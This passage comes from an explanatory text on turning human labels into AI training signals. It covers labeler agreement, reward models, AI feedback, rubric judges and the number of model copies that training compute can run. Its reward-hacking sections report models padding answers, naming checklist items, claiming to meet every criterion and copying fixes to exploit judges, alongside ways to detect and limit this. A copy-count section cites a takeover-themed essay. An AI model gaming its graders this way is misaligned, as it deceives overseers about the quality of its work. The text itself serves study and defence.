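People can also understand the question and still want different things. Suppose 60% of users prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 40% prefer a gentle one. The majority of 101 labelers will choose the blunt answer about 98% of the time. That label is excellent by the usual standard because it is so stable under repetition, but it leaves out what the 40% prefer. Averaging ratings does little better. If half the labelers give a joke 1 and the other half give it 5, the average is 3, a score nobody gave. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting under-represents some groups.

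To tell these causes apart, a developer can ask labelers for reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged whether the labels and explanations, including their own, made sense. In one case, all four rejected an explanation, including the annotator who wrote it, which is good evidence that the label was a mistake. When different labels for the same item passed this check, the annotators had interpreted the item differently. The second round took about 15 hours per person, compared with 26 for the first. Checking every item this way would therefore add more than half to the labor cost, but checking a sample is usually enough.

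Much apparent disagreement disappears under this kind of inspection. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators chose exactly the same answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. Correcting errors and counting answers that could both be true as agreement raised agreement to at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

Even careless errors don't always average out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked about values, and that the resulting inconsistency leans in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random noise would have mostly cancelled out, but buying more labels from the same kind of people would have entrenched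 this bias.

### How much labelers agree

Raw agreement flatters labelers when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For example, two independent labelers who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions agree on 68% of them, since both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If yes and no are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.36.

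Agreement on preference data is similarly low. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa, weighted for the size of the disagreement, of 0.27 in one set of comparisons and 0.39 in another. Labelers disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in the first set and 24% in the second, even after the researchers excluded cases where nobody felt strongly. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a vague request, while errors in the replies contributed to only 14% and 24%. A reward model trained on these choices will therefore learn the labelers' tastes as well as the quality of the replies.

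Experts agree more, at least on whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians grading models' answers agreed 80% to 89% of the time, with kappas from 0.56 to 0.66. The kappas are lower because they discount the agreement expected by chance. For one weak model, only 13.6% of the answers were correct, so two graders randomly marking that share of answers correct would agree 76% of the time. The same physicians agreed far less on how difficult the questions were, with a score of 0.21 on a scale similar to kappa.

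How much lawyers agree with each other depends heavily on the form of the task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between experts on one set of Chinese practice tasks. On another benchmark, it reports 0.91 for attorneys who compared answers in pairs but 0.15 for attorneys who scored with rubrics. The rubrics came from an earlier project, and better ones might have produced more agreement. Still, a developer about to spend $469 on each rubric should first check that two specialists using the same rubric give an answer the same score.

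Scores also depend on who wrote the rubric. The three graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) agreed at least 90% of the time on whether an automatic grader's rubrics and marks were acceptable. But when they wrote their own rubrics, the scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

Low agreement limits accuracy when a question has a right answer. A bound in *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) implies that, in a large group whose correct answers tend to coincide, average accuracy cannot be much above the square root of average agreement. At 68% agreement, that limit is about 82%. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because a group can agree on a wrong answer.

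### More items or more labels per item

A developer with a budget of 12,000 labels can label 12,000 items once or 4,000 items three times. For a test set meant to show which of two models is more accurate, *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that one label per item is best when the budget is large enough. The majority-vote figures show roughly why. A label that is right 80% of the time is right 60 points more often than it is wrong. For a three-person vote, which is right 89.6% of the time, that gap is 79.2 points, or 1.32 times as large. But labeling three times as many items improves precision by the square root of three, or 1.73 times. Dorner and Hardt also searched nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets, and one label per item was consistently best.

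Evidence from real ratings supports this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. The evidence for training data is more mixed. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) ran the 12,000-label comparison above, and Dorner and Hardt summarise its results as favouring more items over repeated labels when fine-tuning language models with realistic label errors. They also cite a 2008 study of decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, in which repeated labelling worked better when labels were very noisy.

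Repeated labels are more useful when the developer wants to know how opinion is spread. One label per item can't show that people are split 60 to 40. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated tests based on real datasets. On toxic comments, telling two models apart by accuracy took 2,500 labels, one per comment. Telling them apart by comparing their answers with the full spread of human answers took only 1,000 labels, but the best arrangement used 120 per comment. That covers only about eight comments, far too few to represent the subjects people argue about online, so a real project would need a bigger budget. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters for a set of chatbot conversations rose from 40 to 100 once its simulations accounted for the same people labeling many items.

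Collecting several labels per item also makes sense when items are expensive to prepare, an exception that Dorner and Hardt acknowledge. With 80% accurate labelers, the rough calculation above shows that three labels per item are better than one once preparing an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labeling it once. One label is enough for a short chatbot exchange, which costs almost nothing to prepare, but a simulated company with a hundred documents costs so much that relying on one person's judgement would be wasteful.

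The number of labels can vary by item. The developer can stop when the first labelers agree and send only disputed items to more people. In simulations, *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) found that stopping once the answer was sufficiently certain, instead of always collecting five labels, let the same budget cover 23% to 50% more images.

Sometimes it is better to spend money on more accurate labels than on more labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 with weak ones at 10 cents for training on simple question-answering tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, buying only good ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. The dollar thresholds are specific to those tasks, but the pattern makes sense because a small budget buys too few good labels to train on, while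 a large one buys enough that adding weak labels only adds errors.

Whatever the mix, the developer should store every individual label, so that it can try training both on all the labels and on majority votes. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows that training on all the labels can make much better use of extra labelers, provided the model's assumptions about how people label are right. If those assumptions are wrong, majority votes are safer.

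For the 100,000 comparisons budgeted earlier, a reasonable plan is to label every item once, then choose 1,000 at random and get four more labels on each. The extra 4,000 labels add 4% to the bill. If the five labels on each item mostly agree, the single labels are probably good enough, as long as they also pass the usual known-answer checks. If they don't agree, someone should read fifty of the disputed items before the developer buys more labels.

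## Turning human judgements into an automatic judge

Xiaomi's training run used about 25,000 attempts per step. If people had judged every attempt, four steps would have required about 100,000 judgements, which would have cost about $333,000 at $3.33 each. Developers therefore collect human judgements once and use them to build a cheaper automatic judge, which may be a reward model, a list of written principles, a rubric or a practice environment with built-in tests.

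### A reward model fitted to comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of the next word. Developers fit it to human comparisons with the formula given earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so the formula can also take this form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose 80 out of 100 labelers prefer summary A to summary B, and 70 out of 100 prefer B to C. The first result implies a gap of ln(80/20) = 1.39 points, and the second a gap of ln(70/30) = 0.85. A therefore leads C by 2.23 points, and the formula predicts that 90% of labelers would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared those two summaries.

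In practice, most pairs have only one label. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the reward model gives A a 73% chance. A labeler who picks A adds 0.31 to the total. One who picks B adds 1.31, and this larger error causes a stronger adjustment, which moves the two scores closer together. Each adjustment also changes the scores of similar texts, so one choice about one pair affects thousands of answers that no labeler has read.

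People compare pairs of responses once, and the reward model trained on those comparisons can then score new responses repeatedly. This works better for qualities such as clarity or tact than for the correctness of a tax memo. The scores also don't show how divided users are. If people prefer one response to another 60% of the time, the two scores differ by 0.41, whether everyone slightly prefers the first response or two groups firmly disagree.

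*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. At the budget's price per comparison, 2,000 would cost about $6,700, and a useful reward model needs many more.

### Written principles and AI feedback

A model can also make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a short list of principles, such as preferring the answer that gives less help to a criminal. The model drafts answers, criticises them against the principles and rewrites them, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewrites. Next, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices combined with human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical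 review, describes this kind of AI feedback as a stand-in for the probability that a person would prefer an answer, so its value depends on how closely it matches that probability.

Humans can contribute as little as a page of text, which the model applies to any request. This works well for general rules of conduct, because one rule about insults or dangerous instructions covers a huge number of conversations. It is a poor fit for specialist work, where a principle of preferring accurate answers isn't enough because the judge also needs information about, for example, which drug dose is accurate.

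Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made the first direct comparison of human and AI feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 using reward models fitted either to human comparisons or to choices made by the largest PaLM 2. The labeling model saw each pair of answers in both orders, because models tend to favour either the first or the second. Human raters then judged the trained models' outputs.

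| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Estimated cost per label | $0.06 | $0.67 |

When raters compared the two trained models directly, they chose the AI-feedback model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Both methods made summaries longer, which accounted for much of the apparent improvement. The cost estimates use 2023 list prices, with GPT-4's price in place of PaLM 2's, and leave out setup and labeler training. The costs differ elevenfold, though, so even fairly large errors are unlikely to change which method is cheaper.

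The labeling model agreed with human choices on 78% of summary pairs. People labeling the same data agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time, so the model had little room to improve. When Lee and colleagues sampled the model's reasoning sixteen times and averaged the answers, its agreement with human choices fell, to 72.8% at the most random sampling setting.

Reward models fitted to AI labels also predicted human choices less accurately than those fitted to human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries), yet the models trained with them did equally well. A developer therefore can't choose between reward models on accuracy alone, and has to train a model with each and show people the results. Ordinary people judge these tasks well, but for medicine and law, Lee and colleagues still recommend trained human experts as the standard.

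### Rubrics applied by a model

For specialist work, people can write criteria for each task and leave a model to check whether an answer meets them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the results into a reward with a weighted average:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. For a question about sudden chest pain, the rubric might require the answer to tell the patient to call an ambulance (essential), ask about current medicines (important), explain possible causes (optional) and avoid blaming anxiety without an examination (pitfall). An answer that leaves out only the ambulance scores 1.9 out of 2.9, or 66%, even though that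 omission could kill the patient. A simple sum is therefore risky when one omission ruins the whole answer.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) points out that partial credit gives the model a useful training signal before it can do the whole task, because an answer meeting 28 of 30 criteria gets a clearly different reward from one meeting 15. Rubrics suit tasks with many acceptable answers but identifiable requirements, such as writing a discharge letter or a legal memo, and are less suited to writing jokes or poems.

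Grading answers with the judge costs very little. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on 321 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated criteria. Over 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, the judge graded 12,800 answers for about $12, or a tenth of a cent per answer. It used each prompt's rubric about 40 times. A $469 rubric used that many times would cost nearly $12 per use. A developer would therefore want to reuse it in later runs, since a thousand uses would bring the cost down to 47 cents per use.

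Models can apply good rubrics about as consistently as specialists. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 law and finance tasks with 19,356 rubric criteria. On a sample of 101 tasks, the best model judges agreed with experts at a kappa of about 0.60, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.59.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, is one of the largest physician-written sets. It reports that 141 physicians produced 2,500 cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each, or 75,000 criteria in all. Each case took 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 to review, which adds up to roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. The reported cost is about 1.6 million yuan, or about $90 per case and $6 an hour. That hourly rate is so low that I would not budget from it, and Zheng and colleagues call the cost an order-of-magnitude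 figure. For comparison, they give the size of OpenAI's HealthBench as 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, by 262 physicians.

### Do people have to write the rubrics?

Both of those sets are primarily tests, but Gunjal and colleagues used part of HealthBench for training and tested the trained models on 1,000 other conversations. A model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with rubrics that a model had written scored 35.9%. A model trained with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, and one fine-tuned on expert answers scored 20.4%.

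The model that wrote the rubrics could see reference answers, and without those answers the score fell to 32.0%. Much of the expert knowledge probably came from the reference answers, which are quicker to write than rubrics. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that machine-written rubrics are enough.

Other results favour human involvement more clearly. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* cites work in which the same judge was about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. Adding more model-written rubrics brought diminishing returns, while adding human-written ones kept helping. *RubricBench* (2026) found that giving models more computing time did not close the gap between their rubrics and people's. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on automatically drafted rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 46.9, and training on drafts of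 the same kind that physicians had revised gave 51.0. Having people revise drafts is a sensible compromise for a developer who can't afford to have them write every rubric from scratch.

Some criteria can serve more than one task. In ClinConsensus, about 42% of criteria appear in a single case and the rest recur. Gunjal and colleagues got poor results from applying one fixed generic list to every prompt, because it missed what each prompt needed. *Health-SCORE* (2026) instead selected the relevant criteria for each prompt from a reusable set, and its models were competitive with those trained on case-specific rubrics. *ClinAlign* turned general health principles into criteria for particular questions, which worked as well as the physicians' revisions, at 51.1. A specialist's work can therefore apply to questions the specialist never saw, as long as something selects the relevant parts.

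### Practice environments with built-in tests

In a practice environment, the model acts instead of just answering. It might work in a copy of a software project or in a fictional company's computer system. People build the environment, describe the task and write tests of the final result. The computer can then reset the environment, let the model try again and rerun the tests as often as the developer wants.

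In mathematics and programming, the tests can be the automatic checks described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that these checks depend on having a verifiable answer. Gunjal and colleagues treat such a check as a rubric with one criterion.

Many office tasks need both a program and a judge to check them. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, which gives an AI agent 100 cases in a simulated medical records system. Its 670 checkpoints combine programs that inspect the records with rubrics for reasoning and documentation. A program can confirm that the agent ordered the right blood test, but a judge has to read the note explaining why.

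A case counts as solved only if every checkpoint passes. With about seven checkpoints per case, an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each one would solve about half the cases. This strictness is good for a test, because prescribing the right drug to the wrong patient is still a failure. For training, a developer may want to give some credit for individual checkpoints, since an agent that fails every case would learn nothing from an all-or-nothing score.

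The initial work is expensive, and a faulty test does damage every time it runs. Xiaomi's agents, for example, sometimes copied a fix instead of writing one.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training with any automatic judge can eventually make answers worse even as their scores keep rising. At first, the answers and the scores both improve. Later, the easiest way to raise the score may be to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

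Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. If an answer scores two points above average, its expected quality is only one point above average, because half the lead is luck. But under ordinary assumptions about the error, a higher score still means higher expected quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a third part to the score, the judge's biases. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, extra paragraphs may improve the answer at first by adding useful details. Once those details run out, padding still raises the score but makes the answer worse.

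Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the large one, then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the gold reward changed.

They measured how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible answers. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed one curve when they picked the highest-scoring of *n* answers, and another under reinforcement learning:

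$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The first curve peaks where its slope is zero, at *d* = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, where the gold reward is 1. For picking the best of *n*, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so a developer would reach this peak by choosing among about 148 answers. Choosing among 16 would give a gold reward of 0.90. Choosing among 60,000 would give only 0.66 and require about 400 times as many answers as the peak.

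Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimization in those methods.

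Above the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues found that adding more raised the peak gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same ones changed nothing. They found no simple rule for how α and β change with the number of comparisons, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. A developer therefore can't calculate how far another 50,000 labels would move the peak. The study's stand-in for people was also perfectly consistent. Real labelers contradict themselves and one another, so their comparisons may be less useful.

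### Two ways to cheat a rubric

Rubrics were supposed to make rewards harder to exploit because they spell out what a good answer needs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judge's decisions.

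With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores rose sharply, but the panel found much less improvement. Early in the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had newly credited, and by the end it rejected 65%. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench scores kept rising. These results weaken the earlier evidence for rubrics, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation.

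The judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or was only on the right subject. A rubric writer can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting a criterion such as "names the drug and its dose" in two.

Even with the strong judge, training in the medical run made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. Model judges usually favor long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is fairly convincing, though I would still want human readers to confirm it.

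The rubrics were probably a large part of the problem. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. These rubrics were machine-made, but even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76% of the weight rewarded including something.

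ClinConsensus shows a sign of the same imbalance. When physicians answered 285 of its cases, other physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. Eleven leading models met 40% to 52% across the full set, as graded by a model judge that the developers describe as strict. The models may have given better answers, but busy doctors also write briefly, and a short answer loses points on a rubric with 30 things to mention, even when its advice is right.

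The damage varies by subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scored answers on whether they were appropriate to the request, and found that rubric training lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, an answer could earn points by naming a checklist item without analysing it. This rarely worked in science, where criteria might require a derivation, so the model added real but unrequested material instead.

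### Catching the failure and limiting it

The training score can't reveal over-optimisation on its own, because it rises whether the answers improve or the model exploits the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge always gives slightly higher scores, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. Developers can also look for longer answers, repeated disclaimers and statements that the answer meets every requirement. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that its judge could reward these statements, and that scores fell when the judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion.

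Another warning sign is that every answer to a prompt gets full marks. In one of that project's runs, all eight answers to a prompt received full rubric credit in 41.2% of cases. The method learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so the model could no longer learn anything from the rubric on those prompts.

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh human labels on the current model's answers. A reward model learns from an earlier model's answers, so as training continues it has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Another 10,000 comparisons would cost $33,300 at the budget's price and would cover the model's new tricks for earning high scores. But collecting them takes time, and further training soon changes the model's answers again. New labelers who also favor confident prose will approve the same confident mistakes.

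Lee and colleagues avoided outdated reward models by having a language model score each answer directly during training. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced by training with a reward model built from the same language model's choices. Direct scoring removes a source of error, but the judge's biases remain, and Gunjal and colleagues' plain 1-to-10 judge did poorly on medical questions.

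Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. A developer can average their scores or, more cautiously, take the lowest. But models' mistakes are correlated, which limits the benefit, as it did for panels of forecasters. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak judge made about seven times as many wrong awards as the strong one, but that both made the different kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Paying for one much better judge may therefore be wiser than adding three cheap ones.

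*Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model can't keep optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods like this don't fix faults in the rubric. If a rubric never mentions a dangerous drug interaction, for example, hiding other criteria won't add it. *RubricArmor* tries to fix such faults before training starts, and the two approaches can be used together.

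Having people check the model on held-out prompts is cheaper than relabeling. Every few hundred steps, people could blindly compare 400 pairs of answers from the current model and the starting one, on prompts never used in training. This would cost about $1,300 and have a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is enough to catch a collapse like the one in the medical run, if people notice it too, but not a slow decline of one or two points. Specialist answers need specialist readers, who cost more. A developer who keeps using the same prompts to choose the best version will also start to fit the model to them. *Autorubric* used the same 81 prompts to select the best version and to measure its gain, so its improvement from 0.756 to 0.795 may be overstated.

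Once a check shows a decline, the developer can stop and return to the best earlier version. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping early. Neither gave a higher peak for the same distance moved.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the rubric's demands. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest, whereas the training judge's score kept rising to the end or nearly so. The signal is promising and takes little compute, but it inherits the rubric's faults, because a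 model can learn to follow a bad rubric very thoroughly.

### Judges that prefer their own style

A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. *Xpertbench* (2026) warns that a model can reward answers for matching its training style rather than for their professional merit. For example, it might rank a neatly formatted page of headings above a nurse's plain but more informative note.

This self-preference is hard to measure, because a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *UDA* (2025) compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings of them. On one set of prompts, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did. But the other judges may prefer the same style as the model being tested, and this method would then miss the self-preference.

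A model may favour its own answers partly because it gives high probability to phrasing like its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce this bias by changing answers' style and the data used in later training. *UDA* notes evidence that large models favour their own answers less when they can see who wrote them, while small models favour theirs more. Hiding the models' names is therefore sensible but may not be enough.

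Self-preference matters most when copies of one model both write and judge answers. If the judge favors a certain phrase, training makes the phrase more common, and a copy of the new model may favor it even more when filtering the next batch of answers. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk, although models from different developers still share many tendencies. To measure the bias, a developer can have people and the judge compare the same 500 pairs of answers, each including one the judge wrote. If people choose the judge's answers 50% of the time and the judge chooses them 65% of the time, the judge needs correcting before it grades anything else.

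## What it costs to copy a trained model, and how many copies can run

Copies of trained models write the thousands of attempts in a training step and often grade them too. The developer pays for training once, then pays much less for each word a copy writes. The gap between these costs largely determines how many copies the developer can afford to run.

### What the developer copies

A trained model is a file of weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, the file is a terabyte. A data-centre link carrying 100 gigabits a second can send it to another group of machines in about 80 seconds. The new copy can do whatever the first one can, whereas a new lawyer takes years to train. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while each running copy needs only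 a few dozen.

One set of loaded weights can generate many separate texts at once. Each text in progress is a stream, and to count workers, we treat each stream as one copy.

### Three tokens of output for every token of training

Let *N* be the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses for each token, and let *D* be the number of tokens in the training text. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so *N* can be much smaller than the total number of weights.

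To write a token, the model multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or 2*N* per token for a model with *N* active weights.

Training on a token starts with the same 2*N* operations, because the model first has to make a prediction. The training program then works backwards through the model's layers to find out how each weight contributed to the error. At each layer it does two calculations, each about as large as the original one. The first passes the error back to the layer before, and the second works out how to adjust the weights. This adds 4*N*, so training takes 6*N* operations per token and 6*ND* in total. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, use the same approximations. The number of tokens that the training budget could have generated is therefore

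$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

The size of the model cancels out. A bigger model costs more to run, but it costs more to train by the same factor.

If a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens over 90 days, the same amount of computing would generate 30 trillion tokens. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training machines could generate about 3.9 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 77,000 streams running continuously at 50 tokens a second each, which is much faster than anyone reads.

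The formula leaves out the computing used for reinforcement learning. Including it would raise the training total above 6*ND*, which would be enough to run the model on more than 3*D* tokens.

### Why the real number is usually lower

The calculation assumes that chips are as efficient at generating text as they are at training, but they are usually less efficient. In training, the text already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens at once. In generation, the model must produce each stream's tokens one at a time, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory again at each step. Generating many streams together helps because they share each fetch. Even so, Epoch AI assumes that generation uses only about 5% to 30% of the chips' peak speed. If training ran at 40% of peak and generation runs at 10%, the 77,000 streams become about 19,000.

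Long documents slow generation further. For each new token, the model also has to fetch stored data about all the earlier text, and a hundred-page medical file produces a lot of it. Reading the file is less of a problem, because the model can process all of it at once.

Long reasoning uses more tokens for each answer but doesn't change how many tokens the machines produce per second. The machines in the example could write 333 billion tokens a day, enough for 333 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. If the model thinks for 100,000 tokens before each answer, they could write about 3.3 million answers a day.

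Developers can recover some of this by storing the weights less precisely, distilling the model into a smaller one, or training a smaller model on more text. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that the last method can cut the computing needed to generate each token about fivefold at the same quality, but requires about sixteen times as much computing for training. This is worthwhile only for developers who expect to generate a great deal of text, but many do. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used as much computing for generation as for training once it has generated 30 trillion. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, that would take less than two days.

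### Why published estimates differ so much

That output estimate comes from Epoch AI, which tried in October 2025 to count the "digital workers" that OpenAI could deploy. Epoch started with the equivalent of roughly 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips that OpenAI seemed to have for running models. It guessed that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, which gave 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it estimated that ChatGPT sent 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, and added a quarter for other software that uses the model, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

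Epoch AI then estimated in two ways how many tokens equal a person's day of work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and dividing the daily token total by this gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining both methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

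*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a much larger number. Karnofsky imagines a future system that can do any intellectual work a person can do remotely, and assumes it takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each.

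| Estimate | What is available | What counts as one copy or worker | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3.9 million tokens a second | 50 tokens a second | 77,000 |
| Epoch AI, by human thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, by software tasks | 19 trillion tokens a day | 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million |
| Computing power of a brain, as calculated by Epoch AI | 10²⁵ operations a day | 10¹⁵ operations a second | about 100,000 |
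| Cold Takes | 10³⁰ operations | 10¹⁴ operations a second for a year | about 300 million |

The three middle rows describe the same computers, so the 800-fold difference between them comes entirely from how they define a worker. Epoch AI says that the brain-based number is about 500 times smaller than its 7 million, but its own figures make it about 70 times smaller. A stream running at 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours. That equals 18 people when measured by thinking speed, but 0.5 to 5 people when measured by software tasks. The software comparison is more useful for planning because it uses the number of tokens a model needed to finish real work. However, it covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and Epoch AI warns that 7 million digital workers could not take over 7 million people's jobs.

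The Cold Takes estimate is higher than the worked example's because Karnofsky imagines a much larger training run and assumes that each copy needs little computation. The example's 77,000 streams over 90 days amount to about 19,000 copies for a year. With 100 billion active parameters, its training would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and Karnofsky's imagined run is about 170,000 times larger. Developers usually use additional training computation to increase *N* and *D* by the same factor, here about 400. Since the computation used for training could generate 3*D* tokens, 400 times as much training text means 400 times as many copies, or nearly 8 million for a year. Karnofsky's estimate is another 40 times larger because a model of that size writing 50 tokens a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 40 times what he assumes. He took his assumptions from a forecast based partly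 on the human brain, so they are weak evidence about language models as developers now build them.

By the same reasoning, a developer who uses more computing for training can run more copies. With 100 times as much computing over the same 90 days, the resulting model takes ten times as much computing to run, but the developer has 100 times as many machines and can therefore run ten times as many streams. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful future model will be able to run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. Amodei has a commercial interest, since he runs Anthropic, which sells access to such models, but his claim is reasonable on these numbers. The machines used for a training run of around 10²⁷ operations could run a million streams at 50 tokens a second,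 if generation were as efficient as training.

### More thinking means fewer copies

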